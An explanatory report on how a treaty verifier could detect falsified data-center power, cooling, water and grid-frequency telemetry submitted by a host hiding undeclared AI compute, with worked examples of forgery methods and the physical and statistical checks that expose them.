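# Detecting Fabricated Data-Center Telemetry by Physical and Statistical Checks

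## Facility telemetry and the ways it can be falsified

Facility telemetry is the stream of time-stamped readings from a data center's meters, sensors and chips. In an AI data center, most of the computing happens on accelerators, specialized chips such as Nvidia's GPUs that train AI models and run them for users. Operators collect telemetry to check electricity bills, keep chips from overheating and detect pump failures. The same readings also carry information about how much computing goes on inside, because every operation on a chip uses electricity, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat that the cooling system has to remove.

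Several proposals for international agreements on AI would give an outside party (the verifier) the right to see a data center's telemetry in order to judge what the facility is doing. But the company or state that runs the data center (the host) also keeps the records, so a host with undeclared computing to hide can alter them before the verifier sees them.

### What a data center measures

The intervals below are typical values, and sites differ a good deal.

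| Reading | What it captures | Usual interval | Who controls the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid intake | Electrical power entering the site | 15 minutes to an hour for billing; a second or less on the host's own meters | The utility (billing meter); the host (the rest) |
| IT power | Power drawn by servers, storage and network equipment, without cooling and other overhead | Seconds to minutes | Host |
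| Coolant flow and temperature | How much water passes the equipment, and how much warmer it comes out | Seconds to minutes | Host |
| Make-up water | Water added to replace what evaporates, drifts away or drains off | Minutes to a day; monthly on a bill | Host; the water utility, if there is one |
| Weather | Air temperature and humidity, which govern how well the cooling works | Minutes to an hour | Host (rooftop sensor); a public weather service |
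| Chip counters | Each accelerator's own readings of power, utilization, memory and temperature | About a second | Host, through the software it runs |

The host can tamper with nearly all of this telemetry. The main exceptions are the billing meter and the weather station, but a host that is a state may also own the power company. Chip counters pass through silicon and software that the host operates, even though they look like the most direct evidence. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) points out that trusting them would require tamper-resistant read-out and certified monitoring firmware, neither of which exists yet.

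Where power is measured also matters. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a few standard electricity meters might cover a whole data center, while precise readings of individual chips could mean redesigning servers to fit a device between each of thousands of chips and its power supply. But a building-level figure includes pumps, fans and network gear, which the analyst has to estimate and subtract. Records averaged over long intervals also lose detail. Large training runs usually make thousands of chips work in step, so the power draw rises and falls about once a second, and a 15-minute average doesn't show this cycle.

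### Why AI agreements would want the data

Many proposals rely on a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a training run needs permission or is forbidden. Enforcing one requires knowing how much computing took place. In the "compute accounting" that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier estimates a data center's total computing from physical measurements, then checks whether the host's declared and verified uses cover nearly all of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a similar method in which the data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets others check it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

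Power is the natural starting point because sites already meter it. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest converting a site's energy use into a rough count of operations, though they concede that such coarse figures may reveal only large violations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that power alone does not distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, still found power monitoring in five of the eight detailed proposals they compared, and reporting of compute use in five, though not the same five. They class power monitoring mainly as a way of finding secret sites, which is a different task from testing the records of a known site.

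As of late November 2026, no known international agreement requires AI data centers to hand over telemetry. The closest thing to a live negotiation is the U.S.-China dialogue on "super intelligence" (President Trump's preferred name for AI), but none of the accounts cited here mentions facility records. Berkowitz (2026) reported the dialogue in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The governments' own statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), cover an exchange of views and a channel for reporting incidents. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the agenda for the November talks in Shenzhen added practices for testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in control. The leaders also agreed there that humans must stay involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China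 leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this and that Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

Another obstacle is that the verification technology is not ready. Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* that rules on data-center computation cannot be verified today but would be verifiable after about five years of serious effort.

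There is no publicly documented case of a host forging the telemetry of an AI data center. This is weak reassurance, since hosts have not yet had to submit such records to skeptical inspectors checking compliance with a treaty. Evidence about how forgers behave therefore has to come from other fields, such as accounting fraud, elections, and pollution monitoring. Wasil and colleagues cite a closely related case, in which economists compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and used the mismatch to suggest that the growth figures were too high.

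### An example facility

A hypothetical site's IT equipment actually draws a steady 100 MW. Its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a facility's total energy to its IT energy, is 1.2, so the whole site draws 120 MW, of which 20 MW goes to cooling and other overhead. Water carries the heat from the building to evaporative cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates and takes the heat into the air. The water leaves the equipment 10 °C warmer than it went in.

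The host understates its IT power, reporting 60 MW in the large lie and 90 MW in the small lie.

| | Truth | Small lie | Large lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 100 MW | 90 MW | 60 MW |
| Total power at a PUE of 1.2 | 120 MW | 108 MW | 72 MW |
| Electricity per day | 2,880 MWh | 2,592 MWh | 1,728 MWh |
| Concealed IT power | none | 10 MW | 40 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, and they put the reliable limit of satellite detection at about the same size. Even a small falsification of 10 MW therefore conceals about as much computing as a separate data center that a satellite might barely detect.

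If the host lowers the IT figure but forgets to lower the grid intake to match, the large lie implies a PUE of 120/60, or 2.0, which would be strikingly wasteful for a modern AI site. The small lie implies a PUE of 1.33, which few people would question.

### Forms of falsification

The simplest way for a host to falsify a record is to multiply every reading by a constant, such as 0.6 for a large understatement or 0.9 for a small one. It can do this in a database or by setting a sensor's calibration low. Scaling preserves the peaks, dips and daily rhythm, so the record looks natural on its own. To keep other records consistent with it, the host must also lower the heat, water and chip-counter readings, but not all by the same factor. Some pumps and lights, for instance, run regardless of load.

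Capping replaces every reading above a ceiling with the ceiling value. If the example facility's IT power fluctuates around 100 MW and the host caps the readings at 90 MW, the reported power is a flat line at 90 MW except where the real power fell below that. Real loads are seldom that flat, so a careful forger adds fluctuations back and has to make them realistic.

A host can delete telemetry in two ways. It can remove hours from a record and blame a sensor outage, or it can leave out an instrument altogether, so that a 40 MW hall draws its power from a feed that no report lists. In both cases, the remaining readings are true. Baker and colleagues say that, to catch such omissions, inspectors may need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and a verifier could compare metered power with the cooling equipment and the heat leaving the site. The unreported hall still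 needs cooling, so the forger must also account for its heat and water.

In copying, the host replaces an incriminating stretch of data with a genuine one, such as a busy week in July with a quiet week in March. The pasted readings have realistic noise and quirks because they came from real instruments, but they don't match the weather. Unless the forger also recomputes the cooling records, the cooling towers will appear to be operating in March air in the middle of summer. Exact repeats also reveal copying, and a forger who knows that will add small changes to each value.

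Finally, the host can invent a whole record, by hand or with a simulation. The record then doesn't have to reflect what happened, so the host can make the numbers as low as it likes. But it also has to make up everything that real equipment would produce on its own, such as sensor noise, drift, faults, and the lag between a rise in power and a rise in water temperature. Hosts can also mix these methods, for example by inventing the power record and scaling the water record.

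In a staged load, the host really consumes the reported power but arranges the consumption to look like a different activity. For example, it might run filler work so that a training run resembles a service answering users' requests. A conservation-of-energy check cannot detect this, because the readings are accurate and the energy balance holds.

### With a trusted meter and without one

Most published work on checking AI through power assumes that the verifier has a trusted meter, one that the verifier owns and the host cannot tamper with. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the verifier installs the meter and chooses its specification, and the host cannot forge its noise. The host may do anything behind the meter, including rearranging its jobs and smoothing its load, but the model excludes tampering with the meter itself. Kimpson, Baker and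 Graham's study of covert compute makes a stricter assumption, that the trace differs from the true power only by random error that averages to zero. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses a current probe clamped to the supply of a single GPU, and again the operator cannot touch the probe.

These assumptions are reasonable for papers that ask what the host is running, but they leave out the possibility that the numbers are false. Making them hold in practice would take some work. Baker and colleagues list tamper-evident enclosures with random inspections, cameras, and designs that both sides have vetted. Both sides need to vet the designs because the host will worry that a foreign meter is a spying device. Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the verification approaches they review need years of research before anyone could use them.

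So an early agreement may well leave the verifier with only the host's records. With a trusted meter, the verifier can rely on the measured energy and check whether it is higher than the declared work can explain, since hidden work can only add energy, as Kimpson and colleagues observe in the covert-compute study. In a forged record, the reported power is instead too low for the heat, the water use, or the number of chips. The verifier can't rely on any single figure from the host, and has to check whether the host's records agree with one another and with outside records, meaning measurements of the site or its surroundings that the host did not produce.

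Intermediate arrangements are probably more realistic than either extreme. For example, a verifier might have only a sealed meter on the main grid connection. The verifier could then measure grid intake independently but would have to rely on the host's reports for on-site generation, the split between IT and cooling power, and all water figures.

### How the tests work

In nearly all the tests, the analyst predicts a reading from physics or from other records and subtracts the prediction from the reported value. The difference is the residual. Even genuine records have nonzero residuals, since sensors err and predictions are rough, so the analyst sets a threshold beyond which a residual counts as suspicious. The threshold determines the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine records that the test flags.

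Suppose a verifier can estimate the example facility's total power from outside with a standard error of 6 MW (an assumed figure, 5% of the true 120 MW). If the errors are normally distributed, a threshold that flags reports more than 14 MW below the estimate has a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Under the large lie, the host reports 72 MW, which is 48 MW below the true figure, and the test detects it almost every time. Under the small lie, the report is on average 12 MW below the estimate, and the test detects it about 37% of the time. Lowering the threshold would detect more small lies but also flag more honest hosts.

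A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, run on every five-minute stretch of data, produces about three false alarms a day at a single honest site. To limit these, Kimpson's monitor for one GPU sounds an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows cross the threshold. With this rule, it raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* stated that no published study had quantified false positives for detecting training from power. The rates published since then come from simulated facilities and a single GPU, and they are for detecting training, not forgery.

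The same arithmetic explains why a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. In the example, the small lie is 37 times as likely as an honest report to fail, while an honest report is only about 1.6 times as likely as the small lie to pass. A verifier who began with a 10% suspicion of the small lie would move to about 80% after a failure and about 7% after a pass. A failure does not prove forgery, because a drifting sensor also fails the test. These figures assume that the forger altered the power record but not the evidence used for the estimate. If the host also supplied that evidence and altered both to match, a pass is almost no evidence of honesty.

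The threshold can also be wrong, because it is set from records the analyst takes to be genuine, and in the host-only case the host supplies them. Kimpson's detector learned what permitted work looks like and took its threshold from 340 five-second windows of such work. When he mixed 18 windows of forbidden training into those 340, the detector no longer caught a run that hid training beside permitted work, and it raised no extra alarms to warn anyone. He calls this a silent failure, as opposed to a loud one, in which the detector keeps flagging innocent work and the verifier can see that something is broken.

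Running the test on data it should flag is a partial remedy. This exposed the fault in one of Kimpson's silently failing monitors, which flagged 0.17% of windows of undisguised training, where a working monitor flagged all of them. An analyst of facility records can do the equivalent by taking a record believed genuine, scaling a copy down by 10%, and checking whether the test flags the copy. But the check failed in the case of the 18 slipped windows, because the corrupted detector still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training and failed only on disguised training.

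## What records to request and what to compare them with

The verifier should ask for the readings as the instruments produced them, from every instrument on the site and for one unbroken period. If the host chooses the format, it will probably send cleaned hourly totals in megawatts with no gaps, which a forger can write in an afternoon.

### The data request

The request starts with the site's electrical and piping drawings and a list of every meter and sensor, with serial numbers. Without that list, an analyst cannot tell when an installed instrument is sending no data. The table gives reasonable rates to ask for, though no agreed standard exists.

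| Channel | Rate to request | Raw form |
|---|---|---|
| Every grid feed | At least 2 readings a second | Volts, amperes and frequency, plus the meter's running energy total |
| On-site generators and batteries | 1 a second | Output of each unit, plus fuel-meter counts |
| IT power at each distribution unit (a cabinet that feeds server racks) | At least 2 a second | Volts and amperes |
| Pumps, fans and chillers | Every 10 seconds | Power and speed of each machine |
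| Coolant flow, supply and return temperature | Every 10 seconds | Sensor signal before conversion |
| Make-up and drained water | Every minute | Running totals in liters |
| Rooftop temperature and humidity | Every minute | Sensor signal before conversion |
| Chip counters | 1 a second | Values for each chip, with its serial number |

Raw units matter because a host can falsify readings by changing how they are converted. A flow meter typically sends a small electrical current, and control software multiplies it by a stored factor to get liters per second. If the host cuts that factor by 40%, every converted reading falls by 40%. An analyst who has the raw signal and the history of the factor can redo the conversion and compare the factor with the manufacturer's data sheet. To avoid detection, the host would then have to alter the signal as well.

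Electricity and water meters keep a running total, which helps when data are missing. Suppose a site normally draws 72 MW, but the host runs it at 120 MW for six hours, then deletes the records for those hours and blames a sensor outage. The meter's total still rises by 720 MWh across the gap, compared with 432 MWh at the normal load. To hide this, the host must lower the total at the end of the gap and in every later reading.

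The verifier should also ask for records with gaps left unfilled. Many logging systems fill an outage by repeating the last value or drawing a straight line to the next one. Some store a reading only when it has changed by more than a set amount, which removes the sensor noise that later tests need. Honest hosts use these settings too, so the verifier should request the settings and the codes that mark substituted values.

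Calibration logs show each instrument's error and when somebody corrected it. If a technician finds a flow meter reading 3% low in May and resets it, the flow record should jump by about 3% that day. The clock data should cover each device's time source and every correction to its clock. If a pump controller's clock is four minutes behind, the water can appear to warm up before the servers draw more power. An analyst who doesn't know about the clock error might mistake that for a pasted record.

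Hosts will reasonably object that second-by-second data exposes their work, since power traces can distinguish training from other uses. Baker and colleagues suggest following the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check device logs on site under the owner's supervision. The raw data would then stay in the building.

### What averaging removes

Averaging power over τ seconds multiplies the size of a cycle at f hertz by |sin(πfτ)/(πfτ)|, which is never more than 1/(πfτ). If a training run's power swings by 30 MW at 0.9 cycles a second, at most about 3 kW of that swing remains in hourly averages. A 0.5% meter error on a 100 MW load is 500 kW, so hourly averages effectively cannot show the iteration cadence.

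Much shorter averages also weaken the training signal. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, averaging over one second cut the signal's strength relative to the meter's noise about a hundredfold. Taking one instantaneous reading per second moved the signal out of the frequency range they searched, because a 0.9-hertz cycle then appears as one cycle every ten seconds.

Hourly averages remove other evidence too. They hide the lag of a few minutes between a rise in power and a rise in water temperature, and they shrink independent sensor noise by a factor of 60, the square root of the 3,600 one-second readings in an hour. A forger also has to invent only 24 numbers per channel per day instead of 86,400.

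Averaging power readings over each hour preserves the energy total. At the example facility, the large lie removes 48 MW from the site's total power. If the verifier has something to compare the records with, hourly data show this discrepancy as well as raw data do. Hourly records are therefore enough to check energy or water use, but they are almost useless for judging whether the readings came from real equipment.

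Storage cost is a poor excuse for keeping only averages. One eight-byte reading per second comes to about 250 MB per channel per year, so a year of data from a thousand channels fits on one ordinary disk.

### Counting unknowns and equations

The channels constrain one another because the same energy and water pass through them. In a simplified version of the example facility, running steadily, five relations hold:

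- Grid intake + on-site generation = IT power + overhead power.
- IT power ≈ coolant flow × temperature rise × the heat capacity of water.
- Make-up water ≈ evaporation + drained water.
- Evaporation ≈ IT power × a factor that depends on the weather.
- Overhead power ≈ a function of IT power and the weather, which the verifier can measure at a baseline visit.

The five equations relate nine quantities besides the weather, so four of them can be chosen freely. In a real facility, the operators choose how much power to generate on site, how hard to run the servers, how fast to pump the coolant and how much water to drain. The equations and the weather then determine the other five quantities.

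Evaporation has no meter, so the host can report at most eight of the nine quantities. The more of these quantities the host reports, the more independent checks are possible.

| Channels reported | Number of channels | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Grid intake only | 1 | 0 |
| Adding IT power and overhead power | 3 | 1 |
| Adding on-site generation | 4 | 2 |
| Adding coolant flow | 5 | 2 |
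| Adding coolant temperature rise | 6 | 3 |
| Adding make-up water | 7 | 3 |
| Adding drained water | 8 | 4 |

Each extra channel is another series the forger has to write, but it gives the verifier another check only if the other channels already determine its value. Coolant flow without temperature rise adds no check, because the forger can claim whatever temperature rise gives the right heat. A verifier negotiating over access should therefore ask for channels that complete an equation and resist giving up either channel of a pair such as flow and temperature rise.

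Records from duplicate instruments are the easiest way to add a check. A second flow meter on the same pipe measures the same flow, so its readings can be compared with the first meter's without adding an unknown. Power readings from 50 distribution units also add checks, because they must add up to the reported IT power, and a fabricator would have to give each series its own noise, faults and maintenance shutdowns.

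A competent forger can still satisfy all these equations by picking 60 MW of IT power, making the other three choices, and computing the remaining series in a spreadsheet. Checking internal consistency exposes careless forgery and makes careful forgery harder, but it cannot establish that the IT power was 60 MW rather than 100 MW. To establish that, the verifier needs at least one figure that the forger did not choose. If an independent meter shows that the grid supplied 120 MW, a claim of 60 MW of IT power implies a PUE of 2.0, which the measured overhead curve would rule out.

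### Outside records and who could corrupt them

Utility and grid-operator metering is the most valuable outside record because it measures energy directly. A private utility also has a reason to keep the record accurate, since under the large lie it would fail to bill for 48 MW, or about $25 million a year at an assumed $60 per MWh. A private host would have to bribe or hack the utility to corrupt the record.

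A state that owns the utility can order it to alter its records. Regional totals offer little protection. A grid that carries 20 GW and loses 5% in transmission has 1,000 MW of losses, and an extra 48 MW would barely show. The state could also attribute the missing power to a nearby aluminum smelter. Measurements at the substation that feeds the site are more useful, because 48 MW is a large share of the load there. The state would have to alter those as well, along with the bills of any customer it assigned the power to.

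Weather data are the hardest to corrupt. Airports and national services share observations internationally, and forecasting centers abroad compare them with satellites and with stations in neighboring countries. If a state shifted one city's temperatures by several degrees, someone would probably notice. Honest site readings can still differ from public ones, since a public station may be 20 km away and the cooling towers' plume can warm a rooftop sensor. Inspectors can't learn anything about computing from weather data alone, but they can use them to calculate how much power and water the cooling should need for a given load, which makes the other records harder to fake.

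Water utilities hold supply bills and sometimes sewer or discharge records. A municipal utility may be independent of a private host, though probably not of a state. Even an accurate bill usually covers a month, so it can confirm the month's total but not the use on a particular day. A site that draws from its own wells or a river can bypass the utility completely. Inspectors then need to find and meter the intake.

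The verifier can collect satellite and thermal images with its own satellites or buy them from several companies, so the host has little chance to alter them. But many satellites pass at predictable times, and a host can idle some of its cooling towers before they arrive. Images are better evidence of how much the site can run than of how much it is running, because the number and size of its cooling units give a rough ceiling on the heat it can reject.

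Permits for generators, water discharge or construction are useful to a verifier when the host filed them years earlier for some other purpose, before it had a reason to lie. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to confirm details of candidate sites it had found in public sources. The sites it identified hold only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, partly because it did not look for smaller sites.

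Fuel deliveries matter when a site generates its own power. Suppose the host reports the 72 MW of grid intake truthfully but generates the other 48 MW with undeclared diesel generators. At about 4 kWh of electricity per liter, the generators burn nearly 290,000 liters a day, or about ten large tanker trucks. A gate camera or a satellite could detect that traffic, and the fuel supplier has invoices. Natural gas arrives by pipe without visible traffic, so the only check is the pipeline operator's meter, and the state may own the pipeline too.

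When one government controls the power, water and gas companies, agreement among their records is little stronger evidence than the government's own word. Faking all three records is still harder than faking one, because more people have to take part. Baker and colleagues include staff at energy suppliers among the people who might report a hidden data center to the verifier.

### Dating a record by grid frequency

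Alternating current runs at a nominal 50 or 60 cycles a second, but the actual frequency constantly drifts by small amounts. Generators slow slightly when demand exceeds generation, which lowers the frequency, and speed up when generation exceeds demand, which raises it. Generators across an interconnection, the area whose power grids run in step, turn together, so sockets hundreds of kilometers apart show nearly the same drift. The drift is irregular enough to identify when it was recorded.

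Forensic audio examiners have used this method for years to date recordings. A recorder plugged into the mains, or running near it, picks up a faint hum at the grid's frequency. The examiner extracts the frequency from the recording as a series f[n], slides it along a reference series r[n] from the same grid, and chooses the shift k that makes the sum of (f[n] − r[n+k])² smallest. That shift gives the recording's date and time. According to Schneier on Security's *Dating Recordings by Power Line Fluctuations*, a Metropolitan Police laboratory in London logged the grid frequency every 1.5 seconds, and prosecutors in a murder trial used the method to show that a disputed voice recording was authentic. *An automated approach to the Electric Network Frequency (ENF) criterion* describes software that does this matching and estimates how strong a match is.

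Hua, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability of Power System Frequency on Times-Stamping Digital Recordings*, measured how long a recording has to be to match it reliably to a reference. They cut segments from recordings of China's central grid, added noise, and counted a match as correct if it fell within ten seconds of the true time. With noise about 300 times as powerful as the grid signal, one-minute segments matched correctly about half the time, even against a single hour of reference data, and five-minute segments about 90% of the time. Segments of eight minutes or longer matched correctly every time against a reference a thousand times as long, as did 32-minute segments against 23 days. Because the test segments came from the reference recordings themselves, these results leave out faults in the recording device and are probably optimistic for real audio.

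Short segments of grid-frequency data can't be reliably matched to a time because similar stretches recur. Even without noise, a ten-minute segment had a correlation of 0.99 or more with about 30 stretches of a one-week reference. Garg, Varna and Wu (2012), in *Modeling and Analysis of Electric Network Frequency Signal for Timestamp Verification*, attribute this to the grid's control system, which makes the fluctuations partly repetitive.

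Grid frequency is easier to check in facility telemetry than in a noisy recording, because a meter on the grid feed measures it directly. Hua and colleagues estimate that one reading every one to five seconds is enough. The analyst also knows the time the host claims, so they don't need to search weeks of reference data. The meter has to be on the grid side of any backup power system, because that equipment can produce its own frequency. A site that generates all its power and runs separately from the grid has no outside reference.

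The test is good at detecting wholesale copying. If the host replaces every channel for a week in July with data from March, the frequency column will match the grid's frequency in March. If the host copies from a site on another grid, the frequency may reveal that too. *ENF Based Location Classification of Sensor Recordings* (Hajj-Ahmad, Garg and Wu, 2013) studies how to estimate a recording's grid from its frequency signal.

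But a host can easily pass this check by keeping the true frequency column and falsifying only the power column. If it has to invent a whole record, it can take the right frequencies from its own socket or from published data such as *Database of Power Grid Frequency Measurements* (2020), which has 428 days of measurements from grids of many sizes. *How Secure are Power Network Signature Based Time Stamps?* (Chuang, Garg and Wu, 2012) showed that substitution is possible even in audio, by removing the grid signal from recordings and inserting a genuine one from another time. The paper also developed ways to detect the editing. Substitution is easier in a telemetry file because there is no sound to preserve, and the forger only has to paste in a column of numbers. A match is therefore very weak evidence that the telemetry is genuine, though a mismatch is strong evidence of tampering or a badly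 wrong clock.

Finer detail in grid frequency is harder to copy from elsewhere. *Phase and amplitude synchronisation in power-grid frequency fluctuations in the Nordic Grid* (2021) compares recordings taken at several sites at 50 readings a second. The recordings look identical on a coarse scale, but each site has its own small fluctuations. *Spatio-temporal complexity of power-grid frequency fluctuations* (Rydin Gorjão, Schäfer and colleagues, 2021) places these differences at time scales below about two seconds. To check for these fluctuations, the verifier needs fast readings from a recorder near the site, since a public reference from another city would not contain them.

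Voltage dips are more practical. A short circuit or a large motor starting up lowers the voltage for a fraction of a second or more, by an amount that depends on where on the network it is measured. No public database gives the dips at one particular data center, so a verifier could put its own recorder in a rented room served by the same substation and compare the times and relative depths of the dips with those in the data center's records.

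The host can submit its real voltage record unchanged, so the analyst should check whether the reported power responds to the voltage dips. A deep dip can make a data center switch to batteries, so that its grid intake falls abruptly and then recovers. If the power column came from a different week, it will show no reaction during the dip, or a reaction where no dip occurred. If the host scaled the true power column, the reactions will still be in the right places, so voltage matching can reveal copied or invented power data but not a simple understatement. The published accuracy figures come from audio recordings, so a verifier would have to measure the method's error rates on facility meters before relying on it.

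### The baseline visit

Most of the equations need site-specific coefficients, which the verifier can best measure before any dispute. Inspectors first check the sensors by clamping a portable flow meter to the coolant pipe beside the host's meter, putting the host's temperature probes in the same ice bath, and connecting their own power meter to each feed. Temperature needs particular care because the water at the example facility warms by only 10 °C. An error of 0.5 °C in that difference shifts the calculated heat by 5%, or 5 MW, which is half the size of the small lie.

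The inspectors then choose a standard computing job and run it at several levels from idle to full power, holding each level for perhaps an hour so that the water loop can settle. This shows how every channel responds to IT power and how long each response takes. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that temporary access to the code would give the verifier correctly labeled data for classifying workloads. Baker and colleagues consider running declared workloads on a separate, trusted cluster of similar hardware, but warn that hidden backdoors in the chips could corrupt the comparison.

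A known load can also expose undeclared equipment. Suppose a hidden hall at the example facility keeps running during the visit and draws 48 MW with its cooling. When the inspectors take the declared servers down to idle, grid intake stays at least 48 MW above what the visible equipment explains. The host can avoid this by shutting the hall down for the visit, but that stops its undeclared work, and repeated visits at short notice would interrupt the work more often. The verifier should change the load in an order the host doesn't know in advance, or the host could adjust the hidden load to compensate.

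The last task is to measure how PUE changes with outdoor temperature and load. Cooling takes more power in hot, humid weather, so PUE measured on one visit in March is a poor guide to PUE in July. The verifier needs visits in different seasons or a sealed meter left in place for a year.

Load matters because some overhead is fixed. Assume that 8 MW of the example facility's 20 MW of overhead runs constantly and the other 12 MW rises in proportion to IT power.

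| Reported IT power | Total if the host scales everything equally | Total that the baseline curve predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 MW (large lie) | 72 MW | 75.2 MW |
| 90 MW (small lie) | 108 MW | 108.8 MW |

If a host multiplies both records by 0.6, they fall 3.2 MW away from the curve, which a well-calibrated analyst might notice. With the small lie, the difference is 0.8 MW, which would be within the measurement error. In either case, a host that knows the curve can adjust the records to fit it.

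Computing speed may also vary slightly with the weather. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day during training of its Llama 3 language model. A baseline covering several full days would show whether the site has a similar daily pattern, which a forger would then have to reproduce.

Baselines go out of date as equipment ages or the host replaces it. An agreement should require notice of changes to the cooling or power systems and a new baseline measurement after each change. Otherwise the host can attribute any departure from the baseline to an upgrade.

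### Committing to the data early

Raw data lose much of their value if the host can edit them after learning what the verifier suspects. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, makes such edits detectable with very little computation. Changing a single digit in the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same fingerprint.

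Every five minutes, say, the host hashes its new readings and sends the hash to the verifier, which records when it arrived. The host keeps the readings. Months later, the verifier requests the readings for a particular day, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the ones it holds. At 32 bytes each, a day's hashes take up about 9 KB. The host should mix a secret random number into each batch of readings before hashing it. Otherwise, if a batch held only a few predictable values, the verifier could try every likely combination until one matched the hash.

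The host can also arrange the hashes of many files in a tree and send only the top hash. If it splits a day into 480 files (20 groups of channels for each of 24 hours), it can later prove that any one file belongs to the set by supplying that file and nine other hashes. The verifier picks files at random and the host doesn't have to reveal the rest, which partly answers the confidentiality objection to high-resolution data. Baker and colleagues propose using hashes in interviews with the host's staff, so that inspectors can check that the declarations an employee reviews match those the host made elsewhere.

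The rules also have to cover honest mistakes. If a technician later finds that a sensor was miscalibrated, the host should add a correction as a new entry and leave the original in place. The rules must also say what happens when the host can't or won't produce a file it hashed. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that nuclear non-proliferation practice offers a precedent for presuming that the host is hiding something worse.

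Commitment doesn't make the data true, because a host can falsify readings at the sensor or in software before the hash. But it has to do so continuously as the readings come in, with only minutes to make the channels consistent, and before it knows which hours a satellite photographed or which days the verifier will ask about. For readings from before the agreement, the host can hash its whole archive on the day it signs, before any data request. That prevents later revisions, but not any the host made during the negotiations.

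## Checking reported power against rejected heat

The heat a data center gives off should match the electricity it uses almost exactly. Chips store no meaningful energy in the results they compute, and the light leaving through optical fiber carries away a negligible amount. Batteries and water tanks can store energy for minutes or hours, but they release most of it within a day. So a host that reports 60 MW of IT power while its equipment draws 100 MW still has to remove 100 MW of heat, and most large AI sites do this through pipes already fitted with flow meters and thermometers.

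### The heat balance

The analyst can calculate the heat that a stream of water carries away from three quantities:

heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Mass flow is how many kilograms of water pass a point each second. Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a substance by one degree Celsius, about 4,186 joules for water. The temperature rise is the temperature of the water leaving the equipment minus its temperature on entering, in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius.

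At the example facility, carrying away 100 MW with a 10 K temperature rise takes about 2,390 kg of water per second. The small false report of 90 MW would need 2,150 kg/s, and the large one of 60 MW would need 1,430 kg/s. If the host lowers the reported power but leaves the cooling-water data unchanged, the analyst multiplies 2,390 kg/s by the 10 K rise and water's specific heat and gets 100 MW.

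The heat calculation depends on which liquid is in the pipe, which a sample can confirm. Some cooling loops contain antifreeze, and a mixture with 25% propylene glycol carries roughly 5% less heat per degree than pure water. A host that falsely claimed to use this mixture could explain away about half of the small discrepancy between its reported power and the measured heat.

Some of the heat also bypasses the water. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) shows simulation settings in which 5% of the processors' heat leaks into the room air and a battery backup system wastes 6% of the power passing through it as heat to the room. With those values, 100 MW of IT power would put 95 MW into the coolant and about 11 MW into the air. *From Facility to Application Sensor Data* (2019) reports a measurement from a working supercomputer, where the water removed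 about 90% of the power drawn.

These leaks make the heat in the water smaller than the electrical power, whereas a host that understates its power makes the heat look too large. To explain the excess, the host has to point to other machines that warm the same loop, such as pumps and backup systems. But those machines run on electricity too, so if the report is accurate, the heat can't exceed the site's total reported power. Under the large lie, the host reports 72 MW for the whole site while the water carries 100 MW, so the reported power can't account for at least 28 MW. Under the small lie, the host reports 108 MW in total, including 18 MW of overhead, and can claim that 10 MW of that overhead ends up in the water. The analyst can refute this only with a baseline measurement of how much overhead heat reaches the loop.

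### How much sensor error the check can stand

Errors in flow and temperature combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the flow meter is accurate to 2% and the measured temperature rise to 0.2 K, or 2% of the 10 K rise. The calculated heat then has an error of about 2.8%, or 2.8 MW. The large lie is 14 times that error and the small lie is 3.5 times.

Real instruments can be much less accurate. *iDataCool* (2013), which describes a computing cluster cooled with hot water, reports an error of 1% for its ultrasonic flow meter and about 10% for the simpler meters on its other circuits. The cluster's water warmed by only about 5 °C, which doubles the effect of any thermometer error. The table applies such errors to the example facility, using a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest hosts. It assumes a temperature error of 0.2 K throughout and errors that are independent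 and normally distributed.

| Flow meter and temperature rise | Error in calculated heat | Small lie detected | Large lie detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% error, 10 K rise | 2.8 MW | 89% | Nearly always |
| 2% error, 5 K rise | 4.5 MW | 46% | Nearly always |
| 10% error, 10 K rise | 10.2 MW | 9% | 94% |

Collecting more data doesn't help much, because a flow meter that reads 2% high today will probably read 2% high next month. Independent instruments help more because their errors partly cancel. If the example facility has ten halls of 10 MW, each with its own meters, the total is accurate to about 0.9 MW. The errors won't cancel if all the meters are the same model with the same fault.

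Reported power also has an error. Some hosts may add up GPU readings instead of metering the electrical supply. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard et al., 2026) cites Nvidia documentation that suggests an error of ±5% for those readings. At 100 MW that is up to 5 MW, more than the error in the rejected heat, so the verifier should compare the heat with metered power.

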